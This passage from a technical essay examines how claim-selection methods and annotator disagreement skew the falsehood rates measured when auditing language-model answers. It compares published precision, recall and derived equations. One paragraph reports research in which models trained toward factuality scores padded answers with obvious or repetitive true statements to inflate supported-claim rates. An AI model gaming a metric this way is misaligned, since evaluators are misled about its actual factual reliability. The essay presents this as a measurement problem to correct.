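An auditor could make the same mistake by testing a classifier only on undisputed sentences. The classifier would then look more accurate than it will be on full answers, where it must also classify disputed sentences.

Most teams in 2025 still fine-tuned encoders. The best system for English added word statistics to DeBERTaV3, much as ClaimBuster had used weighted words eight years earlier. Some teams tried language models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3, which are now well behind the best available.

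The 2026 edition has neither a check-worthiness nor a subjectivity task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three other tasks: finding the scientific paper that a social media post refers to, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles. All three start from a claim that someone has already selected. The most recent CheckThat! results are therefore from 2024 for check-worthiness and 2025 for subjectivity.

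### Which scores bear on model answers

The check-worthiness scores are the least informative about an audit. They measure importance as well as checkability, and some may not involve non-claims at all. In 2022 the English data for check-worthiness contained 3,040 tweets, while the data for deciding whether a tweet made a verifiable claim contained 4,793, probably because annotators judged check-worthiness only for tweets they had already found to contain a claim. If so, the systems separated important claims from unimportant ones without having to recognise opinions.

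The subjectivity scores also measure the wrong property for identifying checkable claims. In *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*, Alam, Struß and colleagues (2025) point out that subjective sentences can contain verifiable claims too, which have to be extracted before checking. The organisers don't present the task as a way to discard sentences.

One CheckThat! task, in 2022, tested the distinction an auditor needs by having teams predict whether a tweet contained a verifiable factual claim. The organisers scored the teams by accuracy, the share of tweets labelled correctly. Although human annotators had found this question easy, Nakov and colleagues report that the best Arabic system labelled less than 60% of tweets correctly, and that the other two teams that entered in Arabic did worse than random guessing. High agreement between people evidently didn't guarantee that the systems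 of the time could learn the distinction.

The estimate for ClaimBuster's two factual classes combined is also relevant, because it concerns factual content in whole sentences. If the program worked as well on Copilot's answers as it did on debates, then out of 1,000 sentences, 630 would contain a checkable claim, and it would select about 422 of these along with 28 others. Its precision would rise from 79% to 94% only because checkable claims are more common in Copilot's answers, and it would still miss a third of them. High precision on model answers is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is good.

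In practice, it would probably do worse than that, because trained classifiers tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. In 2022, one team fine-tuned GPT-3 only on English tweets and came third in English, but the same system scored below a random baseline in Arabic and Bulgarian. In 2024, the Arabic test tweets were about the war in Gaza, while much of the training data was about COVID-19, and the best system barely beat selecting every tweet.

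Model answers differ from debates in ways that would affect ClaimBuster's features. "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining" is a checkable claim with no number, past-tense verb or named person, and many of its words are probably rare in presidential debates. Before relying on any classifier trained on other text, an auditor would need to measure its recall on labelled sentences from the model under audit, including disputed ones.

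## Language models as claim classifiers

ClaimBuster had to be trained on thousands of labelled debate sentences. An auditor can instead give a language model a definition of a checkable claim in the prompt, use it to classify any text, and change the definition without collecting new training data. Nearly all the published tests used models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable and may score higher, but no model can determine from a vague definition which interpretation the auditor intended.

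### AFaCTA's three prompts

Ni and colleagues built AFaCTA in 2024 to reduce the number of sentences that experts have to label. It prompts a language model about each sentence in three ways. In the first, the model answers whether the sentence contains verifiable information, without reasoning first. In the second, it separates the objective content from the subjective, writes out the factual part, and explains why that part is or isn't verifiable before deciding. In the third, it argues that the sentence contains verifiable information, then that it doesn't, and then judges which argument is better. It judges twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, because language models tend to favour an argument based on where it appears.

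The direct answer and the extraction each count for one vote, and the two debate verdicts count for half a vote each. AFaCTA calls a sentence checkable if it gets more than 1.5 of the three votes. Suppose a governor thanks the legislature for funding a project. The direct answer might be "no", because the sentence seems only to express gratitude. Extraction would probably isolate the fact that the legislature funded the project, resulting in a "yes" vote. If the debate verdicts split, the total would be 1.5, and AFaCTA would reject the sentence even though it contains a checkable claim.

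Ni and colleagues ran AFaCTA on the 816 sentences from governors' speeches that their two experts had labelled. It matched the final labels on 86% of sentences with GPT-4 and 76% with the older GPT-3.5. The experts matched them on an average of 93%.

GPT-4 was much more accurate when its votes were unanimous. The table also gives estimates of how many sentences the experts disputed in each half, based on the same reasoning as before.

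| GPT-4's votes | Sentences | GPT-4 correct | Experts correct, on average | Disputed by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 398 | 98% | 95% | 41 (10%) |
| Split | 418 | 75% | 91% | 77 (18%) |
| All | 816 | 86% | 93% | 118 (14%) |

Nearly all of GPT-4's errors (106 of 112) were on sentences where its votes split. Sending every sentence with a split vote to experts and accepting GPT-4's labels for the rest would halve the experts' work and leave only six errors among the labels they didn't check.

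Split votes are a much weaker guide to which sentences people dispute. They flagged about half of all sentences but only about two-thirds of the disputed ones, and the experts had agreed from the start on 341 of the 418 sentences flagged. Another 41 disputed sentences got unanimous votes. GPT-4 matched the experts' final label on at least 35 of those, but an auditor who treated unanimous votes as evidence that a sentence was clear-cut would have missed about a third of the disputes. Measuring human disagreement still takes at least two people labelling the same sentences, including some on which the model's votes agree.

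Asking the same question repeatedly works less well than asking different ones. Ni and colleagues also gave GPT-4 only the direct question 11 times, having it reason before each answer. All 11 answers matched on 58% of the sentences, but they were right on only 84% of those, below AFaCTA's accuracy on the full set. Adding more answers stopped improving accuracy at around 85%. If GPT-4 applies the wrong definition of "verifiable", it can make the same mistake every time. AFaCTA's extra prompts are expensive, though, because developers charge by the token (a unit of text). Extraction uses about 6.5 times as many tokens as the direct question, and the debate about 8.5 times as many.

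Ni and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, on sentences where GPT-4's votes were unanimous. It did nearly as well as when experts had labelled the difficult sentences, and much better than when it was trained on GPT-4's split-vote labels.

### Giving a model the annotators' guidelines

Majer and Šnajder tried giving language models the same instructions as the human annotators of several datasets, keeping the original wording as far as possible. They started with a bare question, "Does the following sentence contain a factual claim?", then added a short description of the task and labels, then explanations of the labels, and finally the examples from the annotation guidelines. The table gives the F1 scores for GPT-4-turbo and the score from calling every text a claim.

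| Prompt | ClaimBuster debates | Governors' speeches | CheckThat! tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| With task and labels | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| With explanations | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| With examples | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Selecting everything | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The guidelines improved results on debates, made little difference on tweets and made results much worse on speeches. The speeches were the same 816 sentences that Ni and colleagues used. With the full guidelines, GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 0.56 on them, far below the score of a program that selected every sentence. That means it missed about half or more of the checkable sentences, unless its precision was worse than random selection.

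GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B all misclassified the same 65 speech sentences under every version of the guidelines, each time rejecting a sentence that the experts had accepted. Examples include a promise to "fix the darn roads" and "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet." Majer and Šnajder suggest that the guidelines are too restrictive, or that the models interpreted them too restrictively. The written rule requires specific detail, and neither sentence has much. The experts had debated hard cases before settling on final labels, so the models were probably applying the rule more literally than the people who wrote it.

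Some of the rejected sentences were also hard to understand on their own. With the full guidelines, adding the sentences immediately before and after raised GPT-4-turbo's F1 from 0.56 to 0.73, still below its score with the bare question. On ClaimBuster's debates, adding the four preceding statements lowered its F1 from 0.92 to 0.86.

The effect of the guidelines also varied by model. On the speeches, the full guidelines raised GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 from 0.71 to 0.80 but lowered GPT-4-turbo's, leaving the weaker model well ahead. An auditor can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on its successor.

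The good results on debates may also overstate the GPT models' ability. The test used ClaimBuster's screening sentences, which probably include few hard cases, and Majer and Šnajder suspect that this widely used dataset was in the models' training data. Even so, BERT, an older encoder, did better than any of the prompts after training on labelled examples, with F1 scores of 0.96 on debates and 0.88 on speeches.

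### How SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify select claims

AFaCTA only labels sentences, while SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify write out the claims to be checked. These three systems determine what counts as a claim at different stages of the process.

SAFE breaks every sentence into short statements, rewrites them to replace vague references such as pronouns, and then checks whether each one is relevant enough to verify. The first step doesn't filter out opinions or trivia, so it produces statements such as "3.2 is a number". Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also removed some verifiable claims. To save time and money, they left the check out when they compared SAFE with VeriScore.

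VeriScore uses a single prompt to decide whether a sentence contains verifiable claims and to extract them. The prompt includes up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it. The model lists any claims that fit the "event or state" definition or answers that there are none. VeriScore extracted 2.3 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, 0.9 from its replies to prompts that users had shared from ChatGPT, and 0.03 from its invented stories. Song and colleagues take these differences as evidence that VeriScore can tell verifiable from unverifiable content. The order is sensible, but a method that missed a third of the claims in every kind of text would produce the same one.

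Claimify checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable before it extracts claims. The prompt for this step includes the user's question and up to five sentences on either side of the one being checked. The model runs the prompt three times with a little randomness, and the sentence goes forward only if at least two runs find something verifiable. A later stage resolves ambiguities in the sentence, or drops it if it can't, and the last stage splits the remaining sentences into claims.

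Claimify's selection stage rewrites sentences that mix checkable claims with interpretation, because the later stages work on whatever text they receive. One Copilot answer stated that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles over time and across regions, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". Claimify keeps the first part and deletes the quoted phrase. Discarding the whole sentence would lose a checkable historical claim, while passing it on unchanged could produce the claim that calligraphy reflects a civilisation's creativity, an interpretation that the verdict step would then have to call true or false.

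Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify's selection stage by limiting it and then removing it. They measured each version's macro F1 across checkable and uncheckable elements. The full system scored 83.7%. The score fell to 74.7% when the selection stage could only accept or reject whole sentences, and to 54.4% without the stage. That is slightly below the 57.3% that SAFE, which breaks up everything, scored on the same test, so Claimify's advantage over SAFE seems to depend entirely on selecting first.

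### Six methods on the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared six methods, all using GPT-4o, on 5,900 of the labelled sentences from Copilot's answers. For methods that extract claims, they counted a sentence as selected if the method extracted at least one claim from it. Besides the methods already described, they tested DnD, which splits and rewrites each sentence in one prompt, and Factcheck-GPT, which sorts sentences into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and other. The last row of the table shows the approximate score from selecting every sentence.

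| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Non-claims correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| AFaCTA | 81.6% | 79.9% | 94.5% | 59.8% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 81.5% | 79.0% | 96.1% | 56.5% |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 98.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 64.3% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 63.7% | 63.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| Selecting everything | 63% | 63% | 100% | 0% |

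Out of 1,000 sentences with this mix, about 630 contain a checkable claim. SAFE would find 627 of them but would also select about 348 of the 370 non-claims, so it would filter out very few sentences. VeriScore would select only about eight non-claims but would miss 203 checkable sentences. Claimify would miss 38 checkable sentences and wrongly select 43 non-claims, so the total number it selects would be about right.

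SAFE's scores may come from an incomplete version of the method. Metropolitansky and Larson describe using its splitting and rewriting prompts but don't mention its relevance check. Including that check would probably have raised SAFE's precision and lowered its recall.

Scoring by element changes the picture.

| Method | Precision by element | Recall by element | Macro F1 by element |
|---|---|---|---|
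| Claimify | 96.7% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| VeriScore | 98.6% | 56.1% | 62.5% |
| SAFE | 81.7% | 87.4% | 57.3% |
| DnD | 81.2% | 92.2% | 56.2% |

SAFE's recall is 99.5% when measured by sentence but 87.4% when measured by element. The second figure is no better than Claimify's, so breaking up everything didn't help SAFE capture more of the facts. VeriScore captured only 56% of the facts, so an audit using it could miss nearly half of what these answers assert.

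However, the element scores are less trustworthy than the sentence scores. GPT-4o divided the sentences into elements and decided which were verifiable, and Metropolitansky and Larson kept only the 81% of sentences where its decisions were consistent with the human label. The other 19% probably included many of the hardest sentences. With 81% agreement, the element prompt would have been about as accurate as AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT if used as a sentence classifier.

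### How far the comparison favours Claimify

The human labels follow the guidelines that shaped Claimify, and its selection prompt shares more with those guidelines than the general definition. All six of the prompt's examples of sentences with nothing to verify, such as "Technological progress should be inclusive", also appear in the guidelines, one with slightly different wording. Several of the mixed sentences appear in both as well, with nearly the same rewrites. Claimify was therefore the only one of the six methods with a large part of the annotators' instructions in its prompt.

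A low score may therefore reflect a different definition rather than a mistake. AFaCTA selected more sentences than the annotators did, as expected given that its definition of a claim includes specific predictions. VeriScore uses a narrower definition, so some of the sentences counted as misses may be ones it was designed to exclude. Checking whether its recall is really as low as 68% would require labeling the same answers under VeriScore's rules.

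The methods were also given different amounts of context, and Factcheck-GPT was given none. The guidelines usually exclude introductions and conclusions, which are hard to recognise without the text they introduce or summarise. Some of Claimify's lead may come from having more context.

Metropolitansky and Larson also left out the sentences that Claimify labeled too ambiguous to use. There were probably no more than about 100 of these, not counting fragments and other invalid sentences, which were excluded separately. Even if all the ambiguous sentences contained checkable claims, counting them as missed would lower Claimify's recall by only two or three points.

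Claimify, with 91.8% accuracy, seems to have matched the final labels more often than a trained human annotator did. The human annotators' alpha of 0.72, with 63% of sentences labelled checkable, implies that two annotators chose the same label about 87% of the time. In two of the three groups of answers, one annotator was an author whose label settled every dispute. The other annotator therefore matched the final labels about 87% of the time in those groups, if disagreement was similar in all three.

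That could mean that GPT-4o applied the guidelines more consistently than people do, or that the prompt reflected the author's own view of close cases. The published accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show which errors were on disputed sentences.

A program that labelled every undisputed sentence correctly and guessed at random on the 13% that the annotators disputed would score about 93.5%. Claimify is already close to that, so a new method that scored 95% on these labels might only be better at predicting one person's decisions.

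The weaker scores are more informative. Even if AFaCTA had got every disputed sentence wrong, its other errors would still make up about 5% of all sentences, and VeriScore's would make up 8%. Both methods must therefore have departed from the labels on many sentences where two trained people agreed, either because of their definitions or by mistake.

The gap between VeriScore and Claimify also depends on the model. When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced GPT-4o with Mistral Large, Claimify's element score fell to 74.9% and VeriScore's rose to 74.8%. With DeepSeek-V3, Claimify scored 76.7% and VeriScore 76.6%. These near-ties suggest that VeriScore's prompt made GPT-4o unusually strict. An auditor's report is incomplete if it names the method but not the model, because the model can change the selection considerably.

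### Newer models and cheaper systems

The most recent models in these tests are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which Han and colleagues used to classify claims in long research reports written by AI systems. Measured against expert labels, both models scored between 79% and 81% F1 at separating "verifiable" claims from the rest. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than the much cheaper GPT-5-mini, although both ran at a low reasoning setting. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models identify opinions, because "verifiable" in this benchmark means that a claim can be traced to a source cited in the report.

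Their test of claim extraction is more relevant. When GPT-5.2 read twenty sentences at a time instead of ten, its coverage of the claims the experts had listed fell from 96% to 93%. GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 92% to 91%. An auditor who processes text in larger batches to save money may therefore miss some claims.

Cost has also led researchers to train small models to imitate large ones. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 evaluating 400 answers with VeriScore's original prompts. They then trained a version of Mistral 7B to extract claims the way GPT-4 does. In a sample of 300 pairs, the two models' claims were identical only 44% of the time, though many of the rest differed mainly in wording.

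In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract and verify all the claims in an answer at once. The model ran 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. On new answers, 83% of the claims it extracted were also in VeriScore's list, and it found 86% of the claims in that list. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with people. If VeriScore's selection is too narrow, VeriFastScore's will be too, and Rajendhran and colleagues warn that wrong judgments about verifiability may carry over.

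VeriFastScore sometimes corrects VeriScore, the system it copies. One answer contained a letter, written in a computer data format, that quoted Admiral Chester Nimitz on courage. VeriScore found nothing to verify, while VeriFastScore extracted the claim that Nimitz had said those words. In another case, both systems treated literary interpretations as factual claims, a mistake that would raise the falsehood rate. An answer about James Joyce's story "Araby" described a chimney and a riverbank as metaphors, and both systems extracted claims about what these symbolise and marked them unsupported.

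Rajendhran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o three examples and asked it to do the combined task. It extracted no claim in about 29% of cases. GPT-4o had done well as part of Claimify, where selection has its own prompt, so the failures probably came from combining the tasks and including thousands of words of search results in the prompt. This is a practical reason to keep selection separate from the verdict step.

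A system can select the right sentence but extract a claim that lacks the context needed to check it. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for such incomplete facts and completes them. When people filled in the missing context, the verdict changed for 24.9% of the incomplete facts. A benchmark that scores only whether the right sentences were selected would miss this problem.

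People can also disagree about claims that a system has already extracted. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether claims were scientifically check-worthy. They agreed on clear statements, such as that micropores are less than 2 nanometres in size, and on clearly vague ones. Most disputes were over claims that could be read in more than one way. A better extractor could prevent some of these disputes by supplying missing context, but not those where the original answer was ambiguous.

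None of these studies tested whether a model classifies its own prose differently from human prose. The nearest comparison is AFaCTA's accuracy, which was 86% on governors' speeches and 82% on Copilot's answers. The share of checkable sentences was almost the same in both (64% and 63%), so the mix of sentences doesn't explain the difference. But GPT-4 classified the speeches and GPT-4o the answers, and the annotators and guidelines changed too. A proper test would have the same people label matched passages written by humans and by the model, then compare the model's precision and recall on each. If one model both wrote the answers and selected the claims for an audit, and it misclassified its own vague generalities as facts or its own facts as opinions, the falsehood rate would be biased, and tests on human text wouldn't reveal it.

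## How labelling disagreement changes a measured falsehood rate

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier selects claims, but not how much its mistakes change the falsehood rate. That change also depends on how often the checker marks wrongly selected non-claims as false, and on how often the missed claims are false. Few studies measure either, but researchers can still calculate the effect under stated assumptions, and a few have scored the same answers with different selection methods.

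### Equations for the measured rate and the true rate

Suppose that each sentence contains at most one claim, and that the verdict step is always right about real claims. Real answers break both assumptions, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Let $P$ be the classifier's precision and $R$ its recall, and define three more quantities:

- $k$ is the falsehood rate among the checkable sentences that the classifier keeps.
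- $m$ is the falsehood rate among the checkable sentences that it misses.
- $u$ is the share of wrongly kept non-claims that the checker marks false.

Of the sentences that reach the checker, a share $P$ are real claims and the remaining $1-P$ are non-claims. The evaluator therefore measures

$$\text{measured rate} = Pk + (1-P)u.$$

The true rate covers every checkable sentence, including those the classifier missed:

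$$\text{true rate} = Rk + (1-R)m.$$

Neither $R$ nor $m$ appears in the first equation, so nothing in a measured rate reveals what the classifier left out. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error:

$$\text{error} = (1-P)(u-k) - (1-R)(m-k)$$

The first term is the effect of wrongly kept non-claims. They raise the measured rate if the checker marks them false more often than real claims are false, and lower it if less often. The second term is the effect of missed claims. Leaving them out lowers the measured rate if they are false more often than the kept ones. The two terms can cancel out, so the measured rate can be correct despite labelling errors.

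### What three methods would report for the same answers

The values of $P$ and $R$ for SAFE, Claimify and VeriScore come from Metropolitansky and Larson's tests on Copilot's answers, described in the previous section. The other values below are assumptions. Suppose that 5% of checkable sentences are false, whether or not a method selects them ($k = m = 5\%$), and that the checker marks 40% of non-claims false ($u = 40\%$). The last column instead assumes that the checker never marks a non-claim false ($u = 0$).

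| Method | Precision | Recall | True rate | Measured rate, $u$ = 40% | Measured rate, $u$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 64.3% | 99.5% | 5% | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% | 5% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| VeriScore | 98.2% | 67.8% | 5% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

From every 1,000 sentences, SAFE selects 627 checkable ones and 348 non-claims. About 31 of the checkable sentences would be false. If the checker also marked 40% of the non-claims false ($u = 40\%$), that would add 139, and more than four-fifths of the "falsehoods" would be opinions, advice and other sentences that can't be false. If $u = 0$, the non-claims would only increase the denominator, and SAFE would give the lowest rate of the three.

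Claimify was the most accurate of the six methods in that comparison, yet with $u = 40\%$ it would overstate the true rate by almost half. VeriScore comes closest to 5% in both columns because it selects so few non-claims, but this result assumes that the claims it misses are no more likely to be false than the ones it keeps.

### How low recall hides falsehoods

Suppose instead that 15% of the checkable sentences VeriScore misses are false, while the rate among those it keeps stays at 5%. Out of 1,000 sentences, VeriScore would keep 427 checkable ones, about 21 of them false, and miss 203, about 30 of them false, so more than half of the false sentences would never be checked. The true rate would be 8.2%, but VeriScore would still report 5.6% with $u = 40\%$, or 4.9% with $u = 0$.

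If 7% of the missed sentences were false, the true rate would be 5.6%, the same as VeriScore's measured rate with $u = 40\%$. The non-claims it wrongly kept would offset the falsehoods it missed. An auditor who tested the method on those answers would conclude that it worked well, but the two rates might not match on another model's answers.

Missed claims may well be false more often than kept ones, because a method is more likely to miss complicated statements than simple ones. In *VeriFact*, four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for missing statements about time or cause and effect, and found an average of 1.24 per answer, compared with 24.5 extracted facts. Omitting such a statement can hide an error, as in the earlier example of a bank failure blamed on a new law.

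The same annotators judged that 12.7% of the extracted facts were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE left out the condition. A checker may then mark the shortened claim false even though the original was reasonable. Such claims break the assumption that verdicts on real claims are correct, because the verdict applies to a claim the model didn't make.

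The claims a method misses could also be more accurate than average, for instance if it skips obvious truths. Low recall would then make the measured falsehood rate too high. Checking the missed claims is the only way to tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

### What happens to non-claims at the verdict step

The value of $u$ depends mostly on how the evaluator treats statements that the evidence doesn't settle. Such statements are common. In the verdict study by Song and colleagues, search results contradicted only 2.8% of VeriScore's claims but were inconclusive for 42%. The results conflicted with each other for only seven of the inconclusive claims, and left at least one part of each of the others unsettled.

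Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". Language models also did worse when they had to choose between all three verdicts. When Song and colleagues later inspected 40 claims that the automatic checker had marked unsupported, they found no direct evidence against them. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results didn't mention stuffed tigers and that period together.

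Suppose a method selects a non-claim, such as one answer's remark that the plant pigment betacyanin "is like a superhero cape". No web page is likely to support or contradict this. If the evaluator counts only contradicted claims as false, $u$ will be close to zero and non-claims will lower the measured rate. If unsupported claims also count as false, $u$ could be close to 100%. Leaving out undecided statements removes most non-claims from the denominator, but also every real claim that the search failed to settle.

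Evaluators can also give non-claims partial credit. *Nomad* (2026) scores the factuality of research reports written by an AI system, and gives a claim 0.25 points out of 1 if its cited sources can't be retrieved. If non-claims received the same score, each would count as three-quarters of a false claim in the measured rate.

If non-claims got the same verdicts as VeriScore's own claims, $u$ would be 2.8% when only contradicted claims count as false and 45% when all unsupported claims do. The assumed 40% is therefore plausible for an evaluator who counts unsupported claims as false. However, doing so also raises the measured falsehood rate among real claims, and the size of the error from including non-claims depends on the difference between $u$ and $k$. If the checker also marked 45% of real claims unsupported, including some non-claims would hardly change the measured rate, which would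 already be far too high because it counted unsupported claims as false.

Checkers don't always reject non-claims, even under the merged rule. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to score answers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them supported, presumably because the titles appeared in the search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 (8%) weren't claims. The sample was designed to contain equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so that percentage is only a rough guide to how often non-claims are extracted.

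Their labels also show how far real verdicts depart from the equations' assumption. On claims where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. On a set of general factual questions, it rejected about 32% of the claims made by the untrained version of Llama. If the same error rates applied there, the correct figure would be nearer 23%. That figure still counts claims as unsupported when the researchers couldn't tell from the evidence whether they were supported.

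True but empty statements have the same effect as non-claims with a low $u$. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to produce obvious or repetitive statements, and found that these models could easily get more than 80% of their claims supported without conveying substantial knowledge. To correct for this, they dropped repeated claims and gave little or no weight to uninformative ones. This changes the denominator, so a rate calculated with such a filter isn't comparable with one calculated without it.

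Amatya and colleagues found similar padding in ordinary answers. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore marked these general claims as supported. When the researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, the share of claims marked as supported fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other factual questions. The filter was often wrong about what to remove, so they treat these drops as upper bounds.

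### The same medical answers under different methods

The clearest measurement of these effects comes from Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*. They had Llama 3.1 405B add explanations and expressions of empathy to 300 replies that doctors had posted on Reddit. They then extracted claims from the expanded replies using FActScore's prompt, VeriScore and MedScore, their own method for medical text. Several checkers judged the claims. The table converts their scores into the average share of claims marked false or unsupported.

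| Extraction method | Valid claims in a hand-checked sample | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by OpenBioLLM | Judged against medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 14 of 75 | 68% | 16% | 55% |
| MedScore | 28 of 39 | 30% | 5% | 37% |
| VeriScore | 9 of 10 | 18% | 6% | 35% |

With GPT-4o as the checker, the rate for the same answers ranges from 18% to 68%. With OpenBioLLM, a medical model, it ranges only from 5% to 16%. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o usually marked invalid claims false, which gives a high $u$, while OpenBioLLM marked most of them true, which gives a low one.

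These figures allow a rough test of the first equation. If $P$ is the share of valid claims, and valid claims are false equally often whichever method extracts them, the FActScore and VeriScore rows for GPT-4o's verdicts imply that $k$ is about 11% and $u$ about 81%. The equation then predicts a rate of 31% for MedScore, close to the actual 30%. For OpenBioLLM's verdicts, $k$ is 4% and $u$ is 18%, and the equation predicts 8% for MedScore, compared with an actual 5%.

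The close match for GPT-4o may be partly luck, because the hand-checked sample covered only three answers. "Invalid" is also broader than "non-claim". It includes claims that repeat others, lack context or have lost a condition. Huang and colleagues classed only 21 of FActScore's 75 claims as unverifiable. The figures are still consistent with extraction errors raising the rate a lot with one checker and a little with another.

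VeriScore's low rates may also partly reflect missed claims. It extracted an average of 3.9 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for MedScore, and found none in 44 of the 300 answers. Huang and colleagues excluded those 44 answers from VeriScore's average. Skipping claims would raise the factuality score only if the skipped claims were marked false more often than the extracted ones. Huang and colleagues argue that VeriScore overestimates factuality because it has a smaller denominator, but extracting fewer claims also reduces the number of true ones.

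### A range from human disagreement

Human labels cause the same problem, since two trained annotators can produce different denominators for the falsehood rate. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, two annotators disagreed on about 13% of sentences, as estimated from the study's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators.

Suppose two annotators each call 630 of 1,000 sentences checkable, in line with the final labels in that study, and they disagree on 130. Then 565 sentences are called checkable by both annotators, and 695 by at least one. The falsehood rates in the next table are assumed.

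| Annotators' labels | Sentences | Assumed share false | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say checkable | 565 | 4% | 22.6 |
| Disputed | 130 | 20% | 26 |
| Both say not checkable | 305 | – | – |

The strict rate counts only sentences that both annotators accept as checkable, and is 22.6 out of 565, or 4.0%. The lenient rate counts sentences that at least one annotator accepts, and is 48.6 out of 695, or 7.0%. If the auditor used only one annotator's labels, the rate would be about 5.7%. With a 5% limit, the model would pass under the strict rule and fail under the other two, even though its answers and the verdicts on them would be the same.

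This gap is much larger than the sampling error that evaluators usually report. For 2,000 independent claims and a measured rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{2000}} \approx 0.0096,$$

or about one percentage point either way. Checking 20,000 claims would reduce this to 0.3 points, but the strict and lenient rates would still be three points apart. A larger sample makes each rate more precise without helping the auditor choose between them.

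Under these assumptions, annotators with an alpha of 0.80, Krippendorff's threshold for reliable data, would still dispute about 93 of the 1,000 sentences, and the measured falsehood rate would range from 4.0% to 6.2%. Narrowing that range to less than one percentage point would require an alpha of about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.86 that Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators reached on the sentences they felt confident about.

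The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If disputed sentences were false as often as undisputed ones, the strict and lenient rates would be the same. If disputed sentences were never false, the lenient rate would be 3.3%, lower than the strict rate. None of the labelling studies above reports a separate falsehood rate for disputed sentences, so the true gap is unknown.

The measured rate probably also depends on the rule for counting a claim as false. Many disputes are about whether a sentence is specific enough to check, and a search is unlikely to confirm or contradict a vague sentence. An evaluator who counts every unsupported claim as false would find a high falsehood rate among disputed sentences, while one who counts only contradicted claims might find almost no falsehoods.

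### Why very low limits are the most exposed

When the limit is low, a few problem sentences can be enough to reach it. The next table shows how high the falsehood rate in one group of sentences can be before the measured rate reaches the limit, if the model makes no false claims outside that group. The first two groups are based on Claimify's precision and recall, and the last is based on the 130 disputed sentences in the example above.

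| Limit | Wrongly kept non-claims marked false | Missed claims that are false | Disputed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 82% | 27% |
| 2% | 29% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

When non-claims cross the threshold, a model fails even if its output contains nothing false. With the assumed $u$ of 40%, Claimify would report a rate of 2.7% for such a model, which is already over a 2% limit. When missed claims cross the threshold, the true rate exceeds the limit while the measured rate stays at zero, provided the checker accepts all the non-claims.

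To certify that the falsehood rate is at most 0.1%, an audit must check roughly 3,000 claims and find none false. At Claimify's precision, about 204 of those would not be checkable claims, and marking one of them false would fail the audit. Claimify would also have missed about 180 checkable sentences in the same answers. Three falsehoods among those would be enough to bring the true rate in the sample to 0.1%.

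Better classifiers would help, but with $u = 40\%$, their precision would have to exceed 99.75% for a perfectly truthful model's measured falsehood rate to average less than 0.1%. Even VeriScore's precision was only 98.2%. Above 99%, the correct labels also become hard to determine, because trained annotators disagree on far more than one sentence in 400.

If the verdict rule counted a claim as false only when the search results contradicted it, $u$ would be much smaller and the precision requirement would be easier to meet. But the rule would also miss any falsehood that the search results didn't contradict, a serious weakness in an audit meant to show that falsehoods are extremely rare.

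### When selection errors change a ranking

Selection errors matter less for comparing models if they affect every model equally. When $P$ and $u$ are the same for two models, non-claims add the same amount to both measured rates, so the model with fewer false claims among the kept sentences still has the lower measured rate. The order can change when the models differ in how many non-claims they produce or in how often their missed claims are false.

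A difference in writing style can be enough to change the measured falsehood rate. Suppose model A gives a lot of advice, so only half its sentences are checkable, while 80% of model B's are. If Claimify did as well on both models as it did on Copilot's answers, its precision would be 89% for A and 97% for B, only because A writes more non-claims. Assume also that 4% of A's checkable claims and 5% of B's are false, and that these rates are the same for the claims Claimify keeps and the ones it misses.

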